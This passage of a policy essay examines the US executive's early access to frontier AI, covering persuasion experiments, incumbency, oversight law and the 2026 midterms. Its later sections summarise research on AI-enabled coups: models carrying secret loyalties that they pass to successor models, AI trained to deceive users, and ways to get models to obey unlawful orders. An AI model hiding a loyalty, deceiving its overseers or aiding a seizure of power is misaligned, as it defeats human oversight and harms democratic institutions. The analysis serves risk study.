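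Britain gives the opposition a more official role. The Leader of the Opposition draws a public salary and by custom joins the Privy Council, a body of senior politicians who swear an oath of secrecy. The prime minister can then share intelligence with the leader "on Privy Council terms". In August 2013 David Cameron briefed the Labour leader, Ed Miliband, before asking Parliament to support military action in Syria. Labour voted against it anyway, and the government lost by 285 votes to 272.

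A British prime minister can brief opposition leaders on anything, including a new AI model, without deciding whether it counts as covert action, but the prime minister chooses what to share and when. American party leaders in Congress have a firmer right to the narrower class of secrets that the Gang of Eight rule covers. A British opposition leader who accepts a briefing cannot use its details in public, and the party's researchers still have no model to run.

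### What reporters and outside researchers can find out

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but agencies can withhold records that the executive has properly classified, as well as companies' trade secrets. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold information about its activities even when that information isn't classified.

After Chinese hackers attacked Google, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the NSA in 2010 for records of its dealings with the company. The agency refused to say whether it had any, and in 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal under the 1959 law. A reporter asking which unreleased models the NSA holds would probably get the same reply. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, cannot rely on that law, which is a point in favour of civilian testing.

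The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest aides, so the public cannot use it to see how those aides use a model. People can request the aides' records only from five years after the president leaves office.

Classification also prevents outside researchers from checking the government's tests. They can pay for Fable 5.2 and measure how well it hacks, but they can't run the NSA's secret benchmark or see its threshold. If they suspect that officials exaggerated a model's danger to delay its release, they can't repeat the test. A researcher with a security clearance might see the results, but would need the government's permission to publish anything about them.

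Reporters learned most of what the public knows about the NSA's use of Mythos from unnamed officials and AI companies. These sources choose what to share, and officials who reveal classified details risk prosecution.

### What anyone can buy

The best argument against worrying about the capability gap is that models anyone can buy are nearly as good as any the government has. The Democratic National Committee can buy Fable 5.2 on the same day as the White House, and free open-weight models are only months behind.

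This objection is right for most political work, such as speeches, amendments and questions for a hearing. Sydney Broome, a congressman's press secretary, told the Post that AI saved her three or four hours a week on tasks such as finding reporters' contact details. Offices whose staff have never written a prompt would gain far more from a week's training than from an NSA model.

The objection is weakest for computer security. A campaign checking its own network for vulnerabilities has to work around the public model's safeguards, while a government team with Mythos 5 does not. Most campaigns could hire a security firm, but the firm could use Mythos 5 only if it were on the government's list of approved users.

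For surveillance and intelligence, the government's data matters more than its model. An analyst with intercepted messages and purchased location records could use an ordinary commercial model to learn things that a party researcher with Mythos 5 could not, so the government would keep this advantage even if everyone could buy the same model.

Commercial access can also disappear, as it did for Fable 5 in June. Customers were able to switch to OpenAI, but an opposition party that had built its research around one company's agents would have lost weeks of work in an election year.

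## Whether exclusive access helps those in office win elections

Incumbents already have electoral advantages unrelated to AI. Members of Congress have name recognition and staff who solve voters' problems, and a president can time announcements and get on television at will. Exclusive access to a model would help the president's party only if the model offered something that opponents couldn't get from commercially available ones.

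### What holding office is already worth

Researchers used to measure the electoral advantage of holding a seat in Congress by how much a member's vote share rose at the first re-election, or how far the party's share fell when the member retired. *Estimating Incumbency Advantage Without Bias* (Gelman and King, 1990) showed that both measures were biased. Members were probably a little lucky in the election they had just won, so the later rise understates the advantage and the later fall overstates it, by about two percentage points each. Gelman and King instead predicted a party's vote share in a district from its previous share there, which party held the seat and whether the sitting member was running.

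By this method, sitting members gained a couple of points in the first half of the twentieth century. The figure began to climb in the 1960s and was around ten by the late 1980s. The political scientist Gary Jacobson later found that it had fallen back to 1950s levels by 2014, as more people voted for a party regardless of its candidate. Sitting members of both parties have this advantage, so opposition members get much of the benefit.

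Presidents also benefit from being in office. *Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Presidential Elections* (Mayhew, 2008) reports that from the 1790s to 2000, excluding the four-way contest of 1824, parties holding the White House lost it exactly half the time when the sitting president wasn't running. Sitting presidents won 20 of the 30 elections they ran in up to 2004. The difference overstates the benefit of being in office, because unpopular presidents such as Harry Truman in 1952 and Lyndon Johnson in 1968 chose not to run again. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected a third time, so the Republicans will probably defend the White House in 2028 without a sitting president. Parties in that position have lost all three times since 2004.

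In *Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field* (2010), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way distinguish ordinary incumbency advantages from an uneven playing field, where the governing side has far better access to money, the media and state institutions, including the law. Its opponents struggle to compete even if votes are counted honestly. Levitsky and Way argue that in many countries this harms democratic competition more than fraud or repression does. A frontier model reserved for the executive would be another unequal resource if officials used it for their party, for example to persuade voters, choose whom to contact, research opponents, time policies or fight over voting rules.

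### How well AI persuades people

The best evidence concerns persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, in which the model argued for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the leading models of early 2025 moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. A month later, around 40% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

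Larger models were more persuasive, but tenfold more computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also used a second model to pick the most persuasive draft replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful groups with privileged access to the best training methods could gain a substantial advantage. The Llama result suggests that a party with a few good engineers could get much of the benefit without that access.

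Opinions on policy are probably easier to change than votes. Two months before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). People also became more likely to say they would vote for the candidate the model supported, by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

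These effects are large for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. They note that roughly a third of the effect in the American experiment lasted a month, but doubt that the effect would carry over fully to a real campaign, where people hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. The participants had agreed to take part and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew the AI would try to persuade them.

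A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, so its advantage seems to come from how many claims it can fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

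In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that held such conversations in June would therefore lose most of the gain by November. A party with a secret model would need to use it in the last few weeks before the election, or go back to the same voters repeatedly.

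All the models in the follow-up were commercial, so an opposition party can already use a model that is more persuasive than a professional canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues note that when both sides can use the best models, power may pass to the companies that supply them, since those companies decide which positions a model will argue for. An executive that could pressure the companies might gain more by influencing the models everyone uses than by keeping a better one for itself. But it would have to do so discreetly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find a chatbot less convincing if they think it is politically biased.

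### Turning conversations into votes

A simple formula shows how much a better persuader could change a result:

change in margin = 2 × share of voters reached × extra share converted

The shift in the margin is twice the share of voters a party reaches, multiplied by the extra share of them it converts beyond what its opponents can achieve with their own AI. The share is doubled because each person who switches sides subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other. A new voter who would otherwise have stayed at home counts only once. If a party reaches 20% of voters and converts an extra one in every hundred of them, the margin moves by 2 × 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.4 percentage points.

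The closest Senate race of 2026 was in Mississippi, where the Democrat Scott Colom beat the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith, by 5,611 votes. Higham (2026), in *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*, gives the shares as 49.24% and 48.66%, a margin of 0.58 points. A shift of 0.4 points would have left Colom just ahead. To win, Hyde-Smith would have needed to convert about 1.5% of the people reached. In Minnesota's 1st congressional district, the Republican incumbent trailed by 324 votes and asked for a recount, according to Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*. The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority* puts that gap at about 0.1%, so converting 0.25% of the people reached would have been enough.

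Both numbers in the 0.4-point example are generous. Reaching 20% of Mississippi's voters would mean getting about 193,000 people to discuss politics with a chatbot for about ten minutes. The extra share converted would probably be smaller too. Suppose the governing party's model was trained with ten times as much computing power as any model its rivals could buy, a much bigger lead than 30 days would normally give. Going by the 2025 experiments, it would be about 15% more persuasive. If commercial AI raises a candidate's support by 2.1 points among the people it talks to, as in the American experiment, the better model would add about another 0.3 points. If it reached 20% of voters, that extra support would move the margin by 0.12 points, or less if the conversations took place weeks before polling day.

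This estimate is rough, since it applies a result about policy opinions to votes. It suggests that a better persuader would rarely decide an election on its own, though it could decide an exceptionally close one. The 0.12 points would barely have covered the gap in Minnesota, and in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

### Records, secrets and timing

Campaigns use statistical voter models, which score each person on how likely they are to vote and for whom. Both parties build these from registration files, consumer data and their own canvassing. The executive also has tax returns, benefit records and purchased location data, but this extra information would do little to improve the messages themselves. Personalising the arguments made AI only 0.4 points more persuasive in the British experiments, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*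 (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones.

The records would be more useful for deciding whom to contact. In the American experiment, Lin and colleagues compared supporters who talked to a model arguing for their candidate with supporters who talked to one arguing for the opponent. Among people who were not already certain to vote, the stated likelihood of voting was 4 to 5 points higher in the first group. Among those who were certain, the difference was less than one point. A campaign that could identify supporters who might not vote would therefore waste far fewer conversations. As with surveillance, though, the advantage would come from the government's data, not its model.

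There has already been one attempt to use officials in this way, though no frontier model is known to have been involved. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had signed a "voter data agreement" with an advocacy group. He worked at the Social Security Administration, and the group wanted to find evidence of fraud and overturn election results in some states. The agency had found no evidence that the group received its data.

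Campaigns can already use commercial models for opposition research, such as searching an opponent's speeches, votes and court records. A restricted model would help more if officials wanted private material, because the versions without safeguards differ most from the public ones in hacking. Russian military intelligence stole and leaked Democratic Party emails in 2016 without such a model, but a model could make similar thefts faster and reduce the number of skilled people needed. Hacking is the most plausible way for the restricted model itself, rather than government data, to affect an election. It would also be a serious crime, which investigators could easily recognise if they found the logs.

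Governments can also win votes by doing popular things at the right moment. In 1972 Nixon signed a 20% rise in Social Security payments, and the larger cheques arrived in October with a leaflet that mentioned him by name. A good model might forecast which counties would benefit from a grant or a tariff change and how soon people would notice. Much of this is lawful, and the opposition could not copy it even with identical AI, because it has no federal agencies to direct.

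The president has less control over voting rules, because the states run elections. When Trump ordered changes to the federal registration form in 2025 to require proof of citizenship, judges blocked them. A better model might help government lawyers draft an order that survives in court. It might help most in the days after a close vote, when they must find and argue over disputed ballots quickly. But both parties have experienced election lawyers and commercial AI, so a model a few weeks newer would probably make little difference.

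### Security agencies that served presidents

A US Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated American security agencies in 1975 and 1976. It found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had permitted or encouraged agencies to handle political intelligence.

Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign is one of the committee's clearest examples. The FBI sent a special squad to the Democratic convention in Atlantic City, officially to help prevent violence. Agents tapped Martin Luther King's hotel telephone and bugged a storefront that civil rights groups were using. They told Johnson's aides what the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, a mostly Black delegation challenging the state's all-white one, was planning. Johnson badly wanted to avoid a public fight over the challenge. His White House also had the FBI search its files for information on the staff of Barry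 Goldwater, his Republican opponent.

The FBI squad that spied at the 1964 Democratic convention had a legitimate reason to be there because it was assigned to security, much as an agency that tests a model has a legitimate reason to hold it. But the spying is very unlikely to have decided the election, which Johnson won by more than 22 points.

Four years later, Johnson had secret intelligence that might have changed the result. NSA intercepts and FBI surveillance suggested that people around Nixon were encouraging South Vietnam to stay out of peace talks. Johnson supported his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, but he and his advisers decided against publishing what they knew, partly because it would have revealed how they had learned it. Nixon won the popular vote by less than one percentage point. This would be less of a problem with an AI model, since a campaign can use a list of wavering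 voters or a well-written leaflet without revealing what produced it.

The Watergate burglars of June 1972 worked for Nixon's re-election committee, not a security agency. However, one of the organisers, E. Howard Hunt, was a former CIA officer, and the CIA had lent him a disguise and a camera the year before. Six days after the arrests, Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to ask the FBI to limit its investigation on false national security grounds. The CIA's deputy director passed on the request but soon refused to go further. That September, the White House asked the head of the tax service to investigate a list of people connected with George McGovern, Nixon's opponent. He took the list to the Treasury Secretary, who told him to do nothing.

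Nixon won 49 states in 1972, so Watergate did not decide the election. The record shows that presidents of both parties were willing to use security agencies against opponents and could hide it for years, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so wins elections. It also shows that stopping or exposing these abuses depended heavily on people who refused to help or later testified. A president with a capable model would need fewer people's help, so fewer people could refuse or testify.

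### What the law forbids

The Hatch Act of 1939 forbids federal employees to use their official authority to influence an election. Staff at the NSA and the CIA may not take an active part in party campaigns even in their spare time. An NSA analyst who used a restricted model to plan a party's campaign would clearly break this law, but the president and vice president are exempt from it. The Office of Special Counsel, a federal watchdog, investigates complaints. Offenders can lose their jobs, be barred from federal employment for up to five years and pay a small fine. The president decides whether to discipline senior White House advisers. In 2019 the office recommended that Trump dismiss one of them, Kellyanne Conway, for repeated violations, but he kept her on.

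Spending law is another barrier. Agencies may spend money only on purposes Congress has approved, and the annual spending acts forbid "publicity or propaganda" that Congress hasn't authorised. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that the Education Department had broken this rule by secretly paying a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote President Bush's school reforms. The Accountability Office can publish such findings but can't punish anyone.

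In Conner's hypothetical, the Republican National Committee secretly gets a model early, which might also break campaign-finance law. The law bars corporations from giving a national party committee anything of value, and that should cover free use of a model that nobody else can buy. If the company charged a normal price, it would be less clear whether the arrangement was illegal.

The law on covert action, 50 U.S.C. 3093, forbids covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media", but it defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad. An official who used a model to write campaign messages for Ohio voters would be outside that definition, though he could still break other laws. Intent is also difficult to prove. If an agency secretly spread good news about a foreign war and the stories reached American voters,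 officials could claim they meant them only for foreign readers.

Secrecy weakens all these laws because each depends on someone noticing a violation. Conway broke the Hatch Act in television interviews and on social media, so anyone could complain. If an analyst broke it on a classified network, the only witnesses might be colleagues who would risk their careers by reporting it. Investigators would need clearances and the model's logs. The analyst's supervisor could describe the work as a study of foreign threats to the election, and that might be partly true. Even a successful investigation would probably finish after polling day, and none of these laws lets the Office of Special Counsel or the Government Accountability Office overturn a result.

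### The 2026 midterms

No campaign is publicly known to have used a restricted model. The 2026 persuasion study cites reports that campaigns use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but nothing indicates that those models were restricted. Conner's example is still hypothetical. Secrecy could hide such use, so the lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring.

The governing party also lost badly in the first national election after the testing order. Democrats took both chambers, and PBS News called their House majority the largest since 1992. With more than 116 million votes counted, they led the national House vote by 13.5 points, which Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026) calls the largest margin for either party since 1974, when voters were reacting to Watergate.

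This result is strong evidence against the idea that the executive's current access to AI makes its party unbeatable. It is much weaker evidence on whether a restricted model could help a party that used it. If nobody used one in the campaign, the election did not test its effect. The scheme was also very new, since the government finished its rules in August and people voted on 3 November.

Other causes could easily have hidden a small benefit. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War, so Republicans were likely to lose some whatever AI the executive had. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, attributes the Democratic recovery to Trump's erratic leadership and a strong group of candidates. Even if a restricted model had moved the national margin by the full 0.4 points in the earlier example,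 it would only have reduced the Democrats' lead from 13.9 points to 13.5. Nobody could detect a difference that small from the national totals. Researchers would have to compare similar voters whom a campaign did and did not contact, and know which model it had used.

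## How a lead in AI could become a hold on power

Republicans will give up control of Congress in January because thousands of people counted the votes, certified the results and will let the new members in. An office-holder who wants to stay in power regardless of the vote has to win the cooperation of people like these or find a way to do without them. The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson and colleagues is mainly about the second option. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and examines what a president, a general or a company's chief executive could do with it.

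### Why rulers need other people

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert them. In a democracy, far more people can obstruct a leader. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the outcry badly damaged Nixon, and he left office less than ten months later.

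Soldiers and police are the most important of the people a government depends on, and they limit it in two ways. It can't treat them or their communities too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd. A government that replaced them with obedient AI would escape both limits, and AI surveillance could help it break up protests before they grew. This could happen without a plot, since a government might make each replacement to save money or match a foreign rival and still come to need its citizens less.

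Governments also need citizens' taxes. Davidson and colleagues note that governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable, and think taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect.

By one estimate, the largest AI company might have chips capable of about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, which the estimate assumes, the company could run anywhere from 1 million to 10 billion AI workers. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, almost five times as many as the average American. Even 1 million AI workers would therefore be equivalent to about 5 million people, more than the federal government's civilian workforce.

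### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues call the first risk factor singular loyalty, meaning that an AI workforce answers to one leader. Developers can train this loyalty into a machine, whereas a general has to earn it from soldiers. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots sometimes follow illegal orders.

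A second route to power is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its owner but works for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Once AI does most of the company's research, one compromised model could build the same loyalty into its successor, and each successor could do the same until one of them runs military equipment. In April 2025, researchers could already train models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

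Exclusive access, the third risk factor, makes both kinds of disloyalty easier to achieve. A president with the country's best AI strategic adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems past Congress, or whether the army's existing AI would obey him during a coup. Plotters normally have to find out whether soldiers would obey by approaching officers, any of whom might report them. An executive with the best research AI could hide a secret loyalty from auditors whose own tools were weaker. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access, because a model might give one person its best work and everyone else slightly worse advice.

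In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson thought that of these factors, singular loyalty could succeed alone, because a president who commands a robot army doesn't need a brilliant strategy. He found success "a lot less clear" with exclusive access alone. The obvious way to use exclusive access would be to get loyal systems installed. By that reasoning, the NSA's early access to models is not enough to keep a president in power. Somebody would also have to replace soldiers or officials with AI that obeyed him.

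### From a few companies to a few people

Exclusive access could arise in two stages, starting with a fall in the number of organisations that have frontier models. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to drive some developers out, and cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by early 2027. A developer whose AI can do AI research might also pull far ahead of its rivals, or a government might merge projects to protect them from spies. The leading project could then extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

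This had not happened by December 2026. When the report came out, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever topped one difficult science test, and the same three companies lead today.

In the second stage, access narrows within the leading project. Companies restrict dangerous abilities to fewer employees, and once AI does the research, most human researchers no longer need the newest model. But a chief executive could demand unmonitored access by saying that the restrictions slow his work. Presidents and military leaders could demand it on national-security grounds, and Davidson and colleagues think employees would find it hard to stop them. Senior figures could also give their own projects more computing power. If AI did all the development, they might not have to tell anyone how good the newest model was.

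The American arrangement of 2026 resembles the start of this second stage, because officials cited security to justify both their own early access and limits on other people's. But the access went to agencies, and if the NSA lets several hundred analysts use a model, any of them could refuse an improper request or report it to an inspector general. The danger Davidson and colleagues describe would be much closer if a few political appointees had a model that the agency's staff could not use or monitor.

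### Coup or backsliding

A coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of power, usually by soldiers. The report counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies. Backsliding is slower, with an elected leader removing the checks on his power one at a time, often legally, by filling courts with loyalists or changing election rules. It can end in what Davidson calls an executive coup, the removal of the last effective check, though people may disagree about when that happened. His main examples are Hungary and Venezuela. He told AXRP that many commentators thought backsliding was well under way in the United States.

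Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and also discuss how AI could assist backsliding. They do not say how large a lead each would take, but their account implies roughly this:

| Route | What must already exist | Exclusive access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI that openly obeys one leader | Widespread autonomous weapons | None |
| Military AI with a secret loyalty | Widespread autonomous weapons and weak auditors | A clear lead in AI research |
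| Hacking the military's AI | Autonomous weapons with shared flaws | A large lead in hacking |
| Secretly building a new force | Automated research and factories | An enormous lead, perhaps a near-monopoly |
| Backsliding | An elected leader who wants fewer checks | Useful but not essential |

AI that is available to everyone could contribute a lot to democratic backsliding. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. For example, a tax agency that can examine only a small share of returns could use cheap AI to audit every donor to the opposition, and each audit might be lawful. A leader could also replace the staff of an electoral commission, who might resign in protest, with software.

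A leader with exclusive access could find legal loopholes and plan political moves better than his opponents could. He would need this advantage for years, because courts and parties keep fighting back, but it might not have to be large. A plotter who relied on hacking would need a huge lead, but perhaps for only a few days. Thirty days' early access in 2026 gave the executive a small, recurring lead, which is closer to what democratic backsliding requires. If AI research sped up as much as Davidson thinks possible, the same thirty days could give the executive a lead large enough for a coup.

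### How much of this AI exists

The report says its scenarios require AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. Models have since acquired some of the abilities those scenarios require. In text conversations, commercial models are more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Mythos can find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and browsers, but that is far short of taking over an army's weapons. AI has also made research at Anthropic much faster, according to METR, but people still direct the research.

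AI's skill at strategic planning is harder to judge. Davidson told AXRP that he expected models to become good at it later than at coding and mathematics, because developers can check a proof automatically but cannot easily check whether a political plan would have worked. Public tests offer little evidence that models are now expert strategists, and in November even the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

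Most of the coup routes depend on machines that can replace soldiers everywhere, and those machines are the furthest off. Davidson said in another 2025 interview that a coup might be possible with weaker technology, since drones already make a difference in some fighting, but that the regular army might take back control. He gave the interview to the Future of Life Institute Podcast, and it also appears as Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

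AI's current abilities are therefore more useful for democratic backsliding than for a coup. A president could already use AI to draft orders, search records and answer critics, but not to replace the army.

### Coordination, legitimacy and rival institutions

A skilled plotter can still fail if nobody follows. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup depends on what soldiers expect each other to do. Most want to avoid killing their comrades and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have won. If nobody contradicts them, the claim can become true. About 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, this way in 1967.

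Singh's theory suggests that superhuman planning may be neither necessary nor sufficient. A clever plan fails if soldiers expect their colleagues to defend the constitution, as American soldiers do. Davidson and colleagues reply that a plotter could convince every commander at once that the others had joined, either by hacking military communications or by instructing an AI adviser that many officers rely on. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that controlling about 10% of military AI might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

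Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need the public to keep working. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI would weaken this check, because rulers could use it to replace people who refused to cooperate. That is plausible only after AI and robots can do most jobs, including physical ones, and until then a general strike would still hurt the rulers.

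The American government would also be hard to take over from one office. The states run elections and have their own police, and governors command the National Guard unless the president takes it into federal service. In 2026 the Pentagon, the NSA and the Commerce Department could not agree on whether to use Anthropic's models. Davidson accepts much of this objection. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the government "isn't a monolithic entity" and that many officials would have to join a plot. He also thinks a coup is harder when several companies have frontier models, since people at all of them might have to cooperate.

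But he adds that the danger could appear and be settled within one four-year term, before voters get a say. The rivalries also depend on the people in each institution. If a president replaced most of a department's staff with AI that followed his instructions, the department would keep its name and legal powers but have no one left to resist him. He could not do this to a state government, which buys its own systems.

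### Whether the AI would obey

Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that such systems might resist abuse better than people because they would be harder to intimidate. If government AI followed the law and reported suspicious requests to several institutions, automation could make a coup more difficult. Much would depend on the choices officials make when they first hand work over to AI.

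Relying on refusals has several problems. A user can lie to a model about what is happening, and a model usually has less information about recent events than an officer would. A leader with exclusive access to a better model could use it to find legal arguments that get weaker models to comply, including loopholes that no human officer would take seriously. Davidson told AXRP that it might also be legal to program military robots to obey the commander-in-chief, although he thinks this would violate the spirit of the Constitution.

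Customers can also object to a model that refuses. The fear that Claude might refuse some military tasks helped the Pentagon defend in court its decision to exclude the model. An army needs equipment that works when it receives a lawful order. But if officials treat every possible refusal as a defect, suppliers will have a strong reason to remove even the refusals that would stop a coup.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the opposite worry, that AI might follow the law too strictly. American independence was illegal under British law. If California tried to secede with wide public support, an automated army would act on whatever answer its designers had built in, and the designers may not have considered the question. Davidson agreed the problem was real but had no firm solution. He suggested that models might estimate how reasonable judges acting in good faith would decide.

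### Davidson's estimate

When Filan asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10%, but called the number "very made up". He thought a few companies would probably build superintelligence and their leaders would probably want more power. But he was less sure that any of them would do something outrageous, or that it would work. He suggested 40% for each of two such steps, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether his answer should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or the government.

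Davidson's 10% estimate is from August 2025 and has no deadline. It covers coups by company executives as well as presidents, so the risk from the executive branch alone would be lower. It also leaves out backsliding short of a coup. Davidson has spent more time on this question than almost anyone, but the estimate is one researcher's guess about technology that does not yet exist. It is high enough to justify precautions, but it is little help in judging the danger from early access in 2026.

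### Whether Mythos changes the odds

An essay from May 2026, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, argues that Mythos made some kinds of coup more plausible because fewer people could now cause serious disruption. It describes a path in six steps:

1. A small group gets early or privileged access to a model that is good at hacking.
2. It finds weaknesses in politically important systems.
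3. It attacks them during a disputed election or another crisis.
4. Institutions struggle to coordinate, and the public loses trust in them.
5. The group uses its existing political or security connections to claim authority.
6. Defenders respond too slowly because they have worse tools and information.

According to the essay, Mythos makes the first three steps more plausible. This path needs no robot army, so it is closer to what existing technology allows than most scenarios in the 2025 report. The essay praises Anthropic for giving defenders the model first, but raises the concern that a private company was deciding who could protect themselves. The government has since taken a larger part in choosing the recipients. This gives an elected administration more say, but it also puts the choice closer to people with the connections that step five requires.

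Readers raised two objections in the comments under the essay. One was that motivated young hackers can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that the break-in rarely decides the outcome. This is a strong objection, because the path becomes difficult at step five. Shutting down a state's election computers would cause chaos, but it would not make generals or judges accept a new ruler.

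The other was that secrecy itself is destabilising. On this view, Mythos resembles the only radio station in a country on the verge of a coup. There are three possible outcomes: someone who holds or seeks power takes control of it, its owner uses it to gain power, or it stops being unique. By December 2026, the first and third had partly occurred. The NSA was using Mythos, while the public had a more restricted version and rival models had caught up with much of its ability. Wider access makes Mythos less valuable to a plotter, but it also gives more people the means to cause disruption.

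Mythos therefore justifies a modest increase in the estimated risk of a coup, mainly because it makes sabotage easier. One commenter expected the first AI-enabled takeovers to happen in "rogue countries". The essay's author agreed, and suggested that the most vulnerable countries would be those with weak governments, a few critical computer systems on which they depend, and little civilian control over their armed forces. The United States has a strong state and a military with a long tradition of obeying civilians, so it would not be among the most vulnerable.

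## Whether AI differs in kind from earlier classified technologies

American presidents have held powerful technologies in secret since the 1940s, and Congress, the courts and elections have survived. If frontier AI is one more such technology, the remedies used for earlier ones may be enough, especially a committee with a legal right to the facts. Nuclear weapons, codebreaking and spy satellites are the best comparisons, because the executive held each of them for years with little or no domestic competition.

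### Nuclear weapons

AI companies that keep dangerous findings to themselves are following the example of the scientists who began nuclear secrecy. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how, starting in 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and others working in the United States withheld papers on splitting uranium without any urging from the government. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never got enough of it.

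The Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2004 report *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the Army hid the project's funding in other agencies' budgets, and the chairmen of four congressional committees approved the money knowing what it was for. Vice President Harry Truman learned about the bomb only after President Roosevelt died in April 1945.

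With the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress made this wartime monopoly permanent and placed it under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs) and nearly all the plants that made it. The Act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission cleared it for publication. Such information is called "born secret" because it was secret from the moment it existed, without an official having to classify it, even if a physicist working privately had produced it. Anyone who disclosed it in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

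D'Agostino (2021), introducing an interview with the historian Alex Wellerstein, explains that secrecy about the bomb seemed to need its own legal category because the bomb threatened humanity in a singular way. The Federation of American Scientists, reviewing Wellerstein's history, calls this policy constitutionally questionable, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether something Morland could uncover had really been a secret.

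CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the Atomic Energy Act may well apply to AI. If a model worked out a nuclear weapon design for a user, the answer could be restricted data even if neither the user nor the developer had ever seen a classified document. But restricted data includes only nuclear information. No statute makes a frontier model, or its skill at hacking or persuasion, secret from the moment it is created.

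### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The 1946 Act also created an unusually strong congressional overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine members from each chamber, no more than five of whom could belong to the same party. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase that now appears in the law on the intelligence committees.

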